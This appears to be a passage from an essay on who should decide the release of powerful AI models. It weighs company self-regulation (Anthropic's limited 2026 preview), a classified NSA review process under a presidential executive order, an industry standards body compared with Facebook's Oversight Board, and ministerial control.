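A board may look less objectionable when compared with the companies that were already making these decisions in 2026. In April Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and offered a preview to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one company made such an important decision without public deliberation or any accountability. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry". A company needs no public authority to decline to sell a product, so the objection is stronger when a company releases a model, because releasing a dangerous one imposes risks on people who had no part in the decision.

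The president is elected, but voters can't judge him on rules they aren't allowed to read. Stanger explains that under Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models the government should see up to 30 days early. Officials showed the detailed framework privately to a few companies in August and did not plan to publish it.

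Stanger considers Hassabis's proposed standards body far better than such case-by-case interventions, but she doubts that an overseer designed by the industry would stay independent. She cites Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting the board.

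This comparison gives a good reason to prefer an open board to a secret review or a company's own judgement, but it doesn't entitle the board to choose how much risk the public must accept. Tucker thinks that giving an independent agency a power that can't meet his principles creates a legitimacy problem with no remedy, and that political control is "sensible" in such cases. Political control can also be open. A minister could publish the experts' assessment and then decide, as Kenneth Clarke did with interest rates in the mid-1990s. Voters would then have somebody to blame, but the minister would again be tempted to approve a risky system before an election.
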